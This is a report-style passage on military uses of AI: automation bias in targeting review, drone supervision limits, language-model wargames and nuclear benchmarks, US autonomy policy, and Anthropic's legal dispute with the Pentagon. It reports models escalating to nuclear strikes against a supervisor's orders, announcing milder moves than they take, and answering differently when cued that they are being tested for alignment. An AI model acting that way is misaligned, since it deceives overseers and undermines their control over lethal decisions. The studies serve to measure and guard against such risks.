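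AI may help more with searching documents than with deciding whether to attack. Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, gave 29 German soldiers 30 minutes to answer questions about the 2017 poison gas attack in Khan Shaykhun, Syria. The soldiers worked from 50 news articles, only about a third of them directly useful. Fourteen had a tool that answered questions, summarised articles and marked names and places. The other 15 had an ordinary keyword search. Seven experienced analysts, who had no time limit and took almost four hours on average, supplied the reference answers.

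The soldiers with AI scored on average over six and a half points higher on a test of 21 questions, each worth one to three points. They did significantly better on four of the seven groups of questions, all with short or largely factual answers, such as how many people had been injured. The other three groups required longer arguments from less clear evidence, and scores on these did not differ significantly. The soldiers with AI also came closer to the experts when they estimated how likely various explanations were, though they were no more confident in their judgements.

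The experiment found no benefit from AI on ambiguous questions, but with about 15 people in each group, it could easily have missed a moderate improvement. Both groups also ran short of time, so they may have done badly on some of the harder questions because those came near the end. Nitzl and colleagues suggest that AI saves time, partly because the experts took much longer than the soldiers. That comparison cannot show a saving, because every soldier had to stop after 30 minutes, with or without AI.

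The tool got two trick questions wrong because it always found some passage that seemed to fit. One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the gas attack, and the correct answer was none. The tool listed its sources with each answer, so a careful user could have checked them, but a list of sources does not warn the user that the question has a false premise.

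Borghoff and colleagues describe the participants as military intelligence analysts. But most were soldiers studying for a master's degree in intelligence, and Nitzl and colleagues say they were not experts in military analysis. Uwe Borghoff is an author of both papers, and another author of the experiment works for Aleph Alpha, the German company that helped build the tool. The result would be more convincing if independent researchers replicated it with working analysts.

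### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Some of the same problems appeared in war long before modern AI. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and its identification system, which is supposed to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles.

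They describe a combination of human and machine failures. An automated decision aid made an error, and established practice in the units favoured the automated settings. The operator could have been following the expected procedure when they accepted the machine's classification. According to Kahn and colleagues, if an organisation tells its staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the people who wrote the procedure, even if the operator shows no automation bias.

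The crews also faced a low base rate of real threats, because coalition aircraft were in the air constantly while Iraq launched few missiles. Many alarms could therefore be false, and an operator who saw only the label on the screen could not easily tell which.

A general rule to distrust the machine would not have prevented every such accident. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. More trust in the machine would have helped this crew, although the Patriot crews had trusted theirs too much. Operators need a way to tell a correct output from a wrong one, such as a second sensor or a radio call to the aircraft.

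### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Supervising a group of drones adds another limit, because a person who is dealing with one vehicle cannot attend to the others. Robotics researchers estimate the maximum number with a formula known as fan-out:

number supervised = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can work acceptably without its operator's attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to understand the vehicle's situation and give it new instructions. If a drone can search alone for 120 seconds and each interaction takes 30 seconds, the operator can attend to four other drones before returning to the first, and so can supervise five in total.

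If the person also has to decide whether each drone may attack, which takes another 45 seconds, interaction time rises to 75 seconds and the result falls to 120 ÷ 75 + 1 = 2.6. The person can fully supervise two drones, and a third would sometimes have to wait. For one person to supervise ten drones with decisions of this length, each drone would have to work alone for 675 seconds, or more than 11 minutes.

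Even these numbers are optimistic, because the formula assumes that the operator is free whenever a drone needs attention. If the times vary randomly around the same averages of 120 and 30 seconds, a standard queueing model gives an average wait of about 37 seconds with five drones and about 14 seconds with three. In an attack, many requests for approval may arrive together. If ten drones send requests at once and each decision takes 45 seconds, the last drone waits almost seven minutes.

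According to Tollast's commentary for RUSI, one operator can direct tens of drones with a planning app, many more than in these results. The figures are for different tasks. An operator can send 30 drones along planned routes with a few commands, but could not examine 30 separate targets in the same time. Measuring the limit for armed drones would require tests that add vehicles until the operator starts to miss errors or respond too late. The Pentagon's orchestrator contest could provide such data once its results are public.

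Simulations can leave out the delay caused by human decisions if no person takes part. In the coastal-defence experiment by Borghoff and colleagues, a scripted program gave the approvals, so the timings include no human deliberation. The researchers point out that requiring authorisation ensures it is given before the mission, but not that it arrives in time. They plan to add a console where people make the decisions.

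In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose changing the human role instead. They argue that detailed control of each machine becomes too restrictive as robots become more autonomous and each person supervises more of them. Their model is mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates choose how to carry out the task.

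Such orders lengthen neglect time, so one person can supervise more vehicles. The person's control then depends mostly on how well the order anticipates events. A ban on attacks near a village protects people only if the commander remembered to include it and the software recognises the edge of the village. Mission command between people also relies on trust in a subordinate's competence at the assigned task. Hepworth and colleagues think machines can meet several principles of mission command in some contexts but not in others.

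### From 30 approvals an hour to 80

In Bloomberg's 2024 report on Maven, an American targeting officer said he could approve as many as 80 targets an hour with the software, compared with 30 without it. If he spent the whole hour approving targets, the average time per target would fall from 120 seconds to 45.

The officer did not necessarily think less about each target. If he spent 90 of the original 120 seconds opening files and copying coordinates between systems, he had 30 seconds left to judge the target. Software that reduced the clerical work to five seconds would leave him 40 seconds. If he had instead spent most of the 120 seconds examining the intelligence, he lost more than half of that time.

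The rate also omits other people's work. Analysts may have examined each target for an hour before it reached the officer, and lawyers or commanders may have reviewed it afterwards. These checks add protection if they use separate evidence, which the reviews at Minab apparently did not. It is also unclear how many targets the officer rejected, how difficult they were, and whether he could keep up the pace for a whole shift.

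When officers review more targets an hour, they can miss more errors even if they become only slightly less careful. Suppose that 20 percent of the proposed targets are wrong. An officer who reviews 30 an hour and catches 80 percent of the errors lets through 1.2 wrong targets an hour. One who reviews 80 an hour and catches 60 percent lets through 6.4. The second officer reviews less than three times as many targets but lets through more than five times as many errors.

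### Remedies and their cost in speed

Training has the most direct support, because the West Point cadets accepted fewer wrong recommendations, although the experiment did not isolate the effect of training. The content of the training probably matters, since people with a moderate background in AI relied on it more than people with almost none in the nine-country experiment. A short course on what the software can do might therefore increase reliance unless it includes practice in finding the software's mistakes. Many of Maven's users gained access only in 2026 and are probably still new to it.

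Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage users to think critically about a recommendation and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

A stricter version makes reviewers record their own judgement before they see the software's. Participants in both aircraft experiments did this, so automation bias may be more common with a display such as Maven's, where the software marks an object before the analyst has formed an opinion. The experiments can't show how large the difference is, because no participant saw the recommendation first.

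The evidence for displaying uncertainty is weaker. A general description of how much the adviser had been tested influenced the cadets but hardly affected the young people in the comparison group. A separate confidence score for each target might work better if it is calibrated for the place where the unit operates. The trick questions in the German experiment also suggest that software should be able to report that it has found no answer.

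Slower defaults, such as an approval button that stays locked for a minute, could plausibly prevent hurried clicking, but the extra time helps only if the reviewer has something to check. In the drone-operator experiment, participants with 15 seconds relied on the AI about as much as those with four, which gives some reason to doubt that a delay alone would help.

All of these measures except training slow each approval. The table shows how invented but plausible delays would affect an officer who now spends 45 seconds on each target.

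| Change to the procedure | Average time per target | Targets per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 seconds | 80 |
| Five seconds to read an uncertainty display | 50 seconds | 72 |
| Own judgement first, 30 seconds, for one target in five | 51 seconds | 71 |
| Approval locked for the first minute | 60 seconds | 60 |
| Own judgement first, 30 seconds, for every target | 75 seconds | 48 |

Even the slowest procedure is faster than the 30 targets an hour the officer managed without the software. A commander could therefore trade some of this speed for better checks and still approve more targets than before. Having the officer judge a random fifth of the targets independently would add little time and would also show how often the officer and the software disagree. The officer must not know beforehand which targets are in the sample, or they may pay less attention to the others.

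### How people perform without the software

Defenders of these systems reply that people make mistakes without machines too. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, argues that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, because imperfect information, memory, fear and lack of time affect them. The available experiments support at least part of this reply. The soldiers with only a keyword search did worse than those with AI, and in DASH 3, fewer than half of the plans people made were valid.

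Any claim about the accuracy of supervised software, like any other accuracy claim, needs a comparison with people doing the same task without the software. The pattern of errors also matters, because ten analysts working alone will probably make different mistakes, some of which a colleague may notice, while one fault in shared software can mislead all ten.

DKI APCSS adds that AI systems can make decisions easier to trace because they record what information a person considered. These records would help investigators after a mistaken strike, but they would not show whether the reviewer understood the image or felt free to reject the target. DKI APCSS distinguishes traceability from accountability, which requires a person who must answer for the consequences.

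## Simulations of crises and the risk of escalation

An officer who approves a wrong target harms the people there, and in a standoff between two armed states the mistake could also start or widen a war. Escalation, an increase in the scale or violence of a conflict, can be unplanned. It is accidental if it results from something nobody ordered, such as a drone firing because of a software fault. It is inadvertent if a commander acts as intended but the other side mistakes the action for something more threatening. Researchers cannot stage a real crisis to test how automation affects these risks, so most of the evidence comes from war games.

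### How automation could widen or contain a conflict

The most common worry is speed. According to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, both Chinese and American scholars have suggested that AI could push the pace of combat beyond human control. Some Americans call this "hyperwar". If commanders hand control to machines to keep up, they may find it harder to limit the fighting or end it. The first day of strikes on Iran was also fast, but it was a planned attack, not a reaction to an enemy's machines.

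Two automated systems could also escalate a conflict by responding to each other. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists "flash wars" among the feared results. If the drones of two navies each answered an attack with 20 percent more force than they received, the tenth reply would be about six times as strong as the first shot. At 30 seconds per reply, this would take five minutes. If both sides answered with 20 percent less force, the tenth reply would be about a tenth as strong as the first shot. Restraint by one side can be enough to stop the growth. If one side answers with 20 percent more force and the other with 20 percent less, each pair of replies is 4 percent weaker than the last, because 1.2 × 0.8 is 0.96.

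Software may also misread an opponent's signals. A captain who turns a ship away may be offering to ease tensions, but software built to track threats might register only a change of course. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research organisation RAND, predicts that machines will be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially those meant to de-escalate. An article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan adds that people will have to deter machines, and machines will have to deter each other.

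Drones may also make fights more likely to start, because a government that risks no crew may be more willing to send aircraft into disputed airspace, and its opponent may be more willing to shoot them down. Finally, a planning tool that favours force could influence decisions even if a person approves every step. In one of the experiments on moral decisions described earlier, an aggressive AI adviser influenced what people chose.

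Some of these mechanisms can also reduce the risk of escalation. The loss of a drone may provoke less anger than the loss of a crew, and better information may prevent panic. Hayden, Abel and colleagues (2020), of Sandia National Laboratories, write that AI could strengthen deterrence in space by helping leaders assess threats faster. If a satellite stops transmitting, software that quickly identifies a collision with debris could prevent retaliation for an attack that never happened. Faster analysis can also leave leaders more time to think. If they have 30 minutes to respond and software cuts the analysis from 25 minutes to five, they have 25 minutes left instead of five.

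### Two real crises

In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike because an estimated 150 deaths would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. An Iranian commander said his forces had chosen not to fire at a crewed American aircraft nearby. If both accounts are true, the absence of a crew made Iran more willing to shoot and the United States more willing to hold back. However, both accounts are public statements by interested parties, and nobody can know how Trump would have responded if a crew had died.

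In September 1983 an automated Soviet early-warning system falsely signalled that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had time to doubt the warning and kept the error from spreading. He judged it a false alarm partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles.

Neither case shows automation making a crisis worse. RAND suggests studying past accidents in which autonomous systems attacked friendly or civilian targets. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are examples, but they happened between allies in a war that had already begun. Researchers can learn from them how such systems fail, but much less about how a rival government would react to a failure.

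### Games with human players

RAND's report includes a wargame in which people commanded forces with AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. Giving up control can make a threat more believable because the side making it can no longer back down, but this also makes the threat dangerous. Survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz, cited in a 2026 paper by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, similarly suggest that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control.

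RAND also concludes from the wargame that crewed systems may be better for deterrence, but that allies and enemies may not see a switch to uncrewed systems as a sign of weaker commitment. It calls the report exploratory. A single game can show that a chain of events is possible, but not how likely it is, and the organisers of any wargame decide how its imaginary machines behave. A stronger test would have many groups play the same crisis, half of them without autonomous systems.

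In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) adapted a commercial tabletop game to include remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles. Human players fought battles between companies of soldiers. Such a game can compare how well the vehicles fight, but it begins after the shooting has started, so it provides little evidence about whether the vehicles would make a war more likely.

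### The first games between language models

Researchers can run far more war games with language models than with human players. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for such studies. In each game, eight copies of one model played the leaders of eight invented nations for 14 simulated days. They chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios (neutral, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

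All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and without a clear pattern. Some entered arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most aggressive was GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained on human ratings of its answers. These models are now long out of date, so the study matters mainly as the origin of the method. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) report in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that in 2025 Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes that violated a supervisor's orders.

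The size of the effect depends heavily on the settings. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the neutral version of Rivera's game with a small model, Mistral-7B. They expected it to escalate readily because its makers had done little to train it against harmful answers. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack, and the average per nation was 6.37. Removing almost all randomness from the model's word choice reduced this to 3.33. Telling the model to think privately about de-escalation before acting reduced the original average by 57 percent, to 2.76. That instruction added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800.

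Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their result does show that users can reduce escalation with little effort. But violence still rose over the 14 days, and the game did not measure whether the calmer nations achieved their goals. If a short instruction can make a model much more cautious, another could presumably make it more aggressive, and a user might do this without meaning to.

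### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the best-known recent games. In each game, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Flash led each of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in total, across seven types of crisis. Each model played each rival six times and itself once. Nine games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns, and twelve had a deadline written into the scenario.

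On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Neither model could see the other's current choice. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that made them one to three steps more severe. Only the model that had the accident was told that it was one.

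| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games in which it reached the level of tactical nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

The win counts exclude games that models played against themselves. In 95 percent of all games, at least one side reached or passed the level of tactical nuclear use, meaning the use of nuclear weapons on the battlefield. This figure may overstate how often a side fired a nuclear weapon, because one of the higher levels is only a threat of a strategic attack. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through accidents, according to Payne's main text, although some of his footnotes describe it as GPT-5.2's choice.

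Threats rarely calmed the other side. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. Announcements were often misleading. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time at low levels, but it went further than announced in 60 to 70 percent of its more severe moves. No model chose any of the eight listed concessions, even when it was losing.

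The rules explain part of this. Whoever chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough lead won the game. A player who made a concession would lose territory whenever the opponent did anything harsher. People trying to win under these rules might also have escalated quickly, but the game had no human players for comparison. The number of accidents also depended on the risk the organiser chose. At a 10 percent risk per action, a game with ten nuclear-level actions would have at least one accident 65 percent of the time.

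The change in GPT-5.2 is harder to dismiss, because the basic rules were the same with and without a deadline. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. A tester who had seen only the open-ended games would have thought it cautious. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so time pressure may not be the whole cause, and that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding.

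### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by researchers at CSIS and the technology company Scale AI, used single questions instead of games. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They varied which country the model was advising and added sentences to some versions, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers.

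In the escalation scenarios, models could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended nuclear threats or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM. Most of these recommended threats, since every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 percent of answers.

These results are very different from Payne's, even though both studies included GPT-5.2. Part of the difference arises because one study counted games and the other counted decisions. At a 2 percent chance per decision, a player would use a nuclear weapon at least once in about 28 percent of 16-turn games. That rate could fit GPT-5.2's behaviour without a deadline, but not with one. The remaining difference probably comes from the rules, the opponents and the scenarios.

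The answers also varied when the researchers repeated the same prompt and changed only the order of the options each time.

| Model | Escalation prompts with the same answer in all five runs | Prompts with both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE | 49% | 17% |
| Claude | 47% | 17% |
| GPT | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen | 37% | 27% |
| Llama | 36% | 20% |
| GLM | 31% | 34% |
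| DeepSeek | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of answers. Caution in one area did not predict caution in another. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

The country that the models advised affected their answers more than the added sentences did. Models recommended a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and in about 10 percent when advising the United States. Adding that the state's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points. Some of the variation between countries may reflect real policy, since Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.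 According to Elbaum and Panter, an earlier study by Jensen and others found that models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. The results may differ because the earlier study used other models and did not focus on nuclear weapons.

### How models compare with people

Jensen and colleagues collected no answers from human experts, partly because experts can disagree so sharply that a fair comparison with models would need a great many of them. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues compared models with national-security experts, using a two-move game about a conflict between the United States and China without nuclear options. The models and experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions.

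In this study, aggressiveness depended on the model and on whether the researchers had it simulate a discussion among the players or simply state the team's decision. Payne's summary, that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, omits these conditions. The simulated discussions lacked real exchange between the players, and the models could not reproduce how a player's background affects their choices. A model that imitates a team of experts may therefore leave out the disagreement that makes a team useful.

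In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six newer models the same briefings and options as groups of American MBA students. The models chose the students' action in 25 to 54 percent of cases in the first round, but in only 16 to 33 percent in the second. The second-round result was no better than chance, since each decision had three to six options and random choice would match the students 17 to 33 percent of the time.

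The fall in agreement may look steeper than it was, because the wildfire game, in which models and students agreed most, had only one round and is therefore missing from the second-round figures. It is also unclear how often a second group of students would have agreed with the first. Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round, but the models mostly justified their choices in terms of stability and cooperation, so they did not simply prefer force. Students are not experienced officials, so agreement with them would not prove that a model's advice was good.

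### What changes with the wording

Adding one sentence to a prompt can change what a test of a language model measures. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 current models how willing they were, from 0 to 100, to start a war to change another government's policy. Each prompt gave forecasts for five factors, each either low or high: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims, and economic cost. Every model judged all 32 combinations ten times. Chupilkin then repeated the test with one sentence added at the start of each prompt: "You are tested for alignment with human values".

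Willingness fell in all 20 models, from an average of 20.7 to 7.3. The factor with the largest effect also changed: it was the chance of success for 17 models without the sentence, and civilian victims for 12 models with it. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support. The weight they gave to civilian victims did not clearly increase overall.

Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone, and he warns that the low scores do not show that the models are safe for military use. Because a supplier's safety test may resemble an exam and a staff officer's request does not, a model may behave differently in the test than in use. A buyer could measure the difference by running the same scenarios with and without cues that suggest an exam.

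Language can have a similar effect. According to Jensen and colleagues, Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. Allies who use the same model in different languages could therefore receive different advice about the same crisis.

### From a simulated president to a planning tool

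In most of these studies, a model plays a national leader or picks one option on a state's behalf. Armed forces are more likely to use language models as Maven's users do, to search and interpret intelligence, or to draft plans. Elbaum and Panter give the example of an officer at US European Command who enters data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. The officer sets the goal, can ask for more options and passes a selection to a commander. A model that acts aggressively when playing a president might still write a balanced list for that officer. It might also leave out the diplomatic option, and a test that records only the model's final choice would not detect the omission.

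A fixed list of answers can also hide what a model would otherwise suggest. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an extra option, and models chose it in 19 percent of the escalation answers. In arms control they chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation. The original list offered only cooperation or refusal, which made the models look less cooperative than they were.

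The main difficulty in judging these simulations is that nobody knows the right answers. A tester can check whether a detector has found a tank, but cannot rerun a crisis to see whether a nuclear threat would have prevented a war. In about 80 years of nuclear weapons, none has been used in a crisis between great powers. A high rate of nuclear threats in a simulation is therefore a reason for concern, but it does not show how often the decisions were wrong.

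Inconsistency is the most useful finding for a commander because it can be measured without knowing the right answer. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, an officer who asks once has a 20 percent chance of getting that answer, and one who asks three times has a 49 percent chance of getting it at least once. Someone who already favours the threat could keep asking until the model recommends it. Staff could guard against this by running each question 20 times and showing the commander all the results.

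None of these language-model studies measured how a model's advice changes what people do in a crisis. Jensen and colleagues propose studying people and models together. For example, researchers could put three groups of officers through the same simulated crisis, one with no model, one with a model that leans towards force, and one with a model that leans towards restraint. If all three groups reached a similar level of violence, the leanings measured in models would matter less than they appear to.

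## Rules on human control and the disagreement over them

American and Israeli commanders answer criticism of their targeting software by saying that people make the final decisions. How reassuring this is depends on what the rules require those people to do.

### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to an attack no matter how the attacker found the target. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) lists three duties: to distinguish civilians from combatants, to avoid disproportionate civilian harm and to take feasible precautions. These duties fall on the people who plan, order and carry out an attack, even when they act on a software recommendation.

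Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. A detector's label is only partial evidence that a target qualifies. The label "truck" does not show whether the truck is military, and even a correct label of "army truck" does not reveal that the army sold it to a farmer last year. The law sets no minimum precision or confidence score. But if a unit knows that about a third of its alarms are false even after careful review, as in the drone survey described earlier, it cannot treat an alarm alone as proof of what the object is.

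The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but the military advantage is harder to compute because it depends on the commander's plan. A bridge, for example, may be vital on the day the enemy retreats and worth little a week later. A fixed allowance, such as the 15 or 20 civilian deaths per junior militant that Israeli officers described, sets the acceptable harm before anyone examines the particular attack.

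Precaution means doing what is feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and times that reduce civilian harm, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. What is feasible depends on the available time and information, so better software can raise the standard. Some of that information is public. The school at Minab, for example, had its own website. If a program can compare a target with public maps in seconds, staff planning an attack days ahead can hardly argue that they had no time to do so.

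With an autonomous weapon, a person has to make all these judgements before launch. The operator may not know which target the weapon will strike, or when or where. A commander who sends such a drone to search a valley for an hour would have to consider the possible civilian harm everywhere it might find a target. This may be manageable in an empty desert but not in a town. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns that the effects of these weapons are difficult to predict and limit, which makes it harder to comply with the law.

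### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The main American rule on autonomy in weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. Hepworth and colleagues note that its definition of an autonomous weapon is the one most often cited. The directive does not ban such weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the revision, noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy.

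Pentagon policy requires designers to build weapons so that the people who use them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force. Neither version of the policy defines "appropriate", according to the Arms Control Association, an advocacy group in Washington. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing the chance to clarify the term.

One argument for leaving "appropriate" human judgement undefined is that the time available varies widely. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, while staff can spend hours on a building they plan to bomb next week. A minimum of five minutes per target would be too long for the ship and too short for the building. But without a definition, outsiders can hardly show that anyone has broken the rule, because officers could call their judgement appropriate whether they spent 45 seconds or an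 hour on a target.

Senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before development and again before it enters service, unless it qualifies for an exemption. The main requirements, according to the Department of Defense's summary, are that the weapon has shown adequate performance and reliability under realistic conditions, that its users follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, and that any AI complies with the department's ethical principles.

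It is unclear how often the Pentagon has used this review. A spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. The deputy secretary can waive most of the review in cases of urgent military need, so Breaking Defense (2023) infers that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or some had received waivers. The two explanations have very different implications for safety, and the public record does not show which is right.

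The directive governs weapon systems, so decision support largely falls outside it. A Tomahawk missile flies to coordinates that people have approved. It does not select its own target, so it needs no senior review as an autonomous weapon, even if software proposed the coordinates. Tests of the missile can show that it reaches the coordinates, but not whether there is a school there. The older text, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), also excluded unarmed uncrewed vehicles, including reconnaissance drones that found targets for other weapons.

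### The "AI-first" strategy and the purchase of software

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" fighting force and directs the department to redesign its workflows and operational concepts around current AI capabilities, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The article, from September 2026, still treats the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 as current.

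Redesigning the workflow is sensible, since Maven's developers found that it brought larger gains than better detection models did. But planners may fix the number of targets first and leave reviewers only the time that remains. They could instead set the number of targets according to how long review takes. If each target needs ten minutes and ten reviewers work 12 hours a day, the unit can approve at most 720 targets a day, however many the software proposes.

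Oliverio was reporting on a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". The person pressing it may lack the information, time or ability to challenge the software, which is consistent with the experiments on automation bias.

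The rules for buying software could require programmes to plan for this problem. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main procedure for buying software. It follows two hypothetical programmes, one AI and one conventional, through the planning phase and checks whether official guidance gives explicit, partial or no support at each decision.

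Programmes must produce strategies for acquisition, testing, cybersecurity and product support. Lugo and Davis found that AI-specific controls, including human oversight, are scattered across supplemental documents instead of being built into those required documents, so each programme office has to interpret the guidance for itself. The core rules also give weak or no direction on when to retrain a model or what to do if its performance declines.

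This study examines paperwork, using an imaginary programme and a list of documents from November 2025. A conscientious office could still write a good oversight plan into its test strategy, but an auditor can more easily ask why a required document is missing than why an office ignored optional advice.

### Anthropic and "all lawful purposes"

A supplier can also restrict how a military uses its product. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The two then failed to agree on the terms of use. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States.

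American policy permits autonomous weapons that pass review or receive a waiver, so "all lawful purposes" could include them. Anthropic's restriction was therefore stricter than the Pentagon's rule. But the restriction did not cover software that proposes targets for a person to approve, which is how Maven reportedly used Claude in the war with Iran. Accepting the company's terms would not by itself have required a more careful review of the Minab target.

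Anthropic's argument about weapons was partly technical. The company said that Claude was not ready for safe use in fully autonomous lethal weapons, according to the *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon's supporters object to letting a company make this decision. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues for the America First Policy Institute that a military faces operational uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

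According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. This is hard to reconcile with the two restrictions in most accounts, and with reports that Claude supported operations in Iran. Michael may have been describing other terms or interpreting the two restrictions broadly, and the full contract would show which.

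On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. The results differed:

- In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in August. She found one designation unlawful and an attempt to punish the company for its public criticism. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim".
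- In Washington, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to block tasks the department considered necessary and authorised, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority did not think the law required a bad motive.

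Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting in the Washington case, did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", a phrase used in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The facts about control were also less clear than the majority's conclusion might suggest. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The majority considered it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory supply altered updates.

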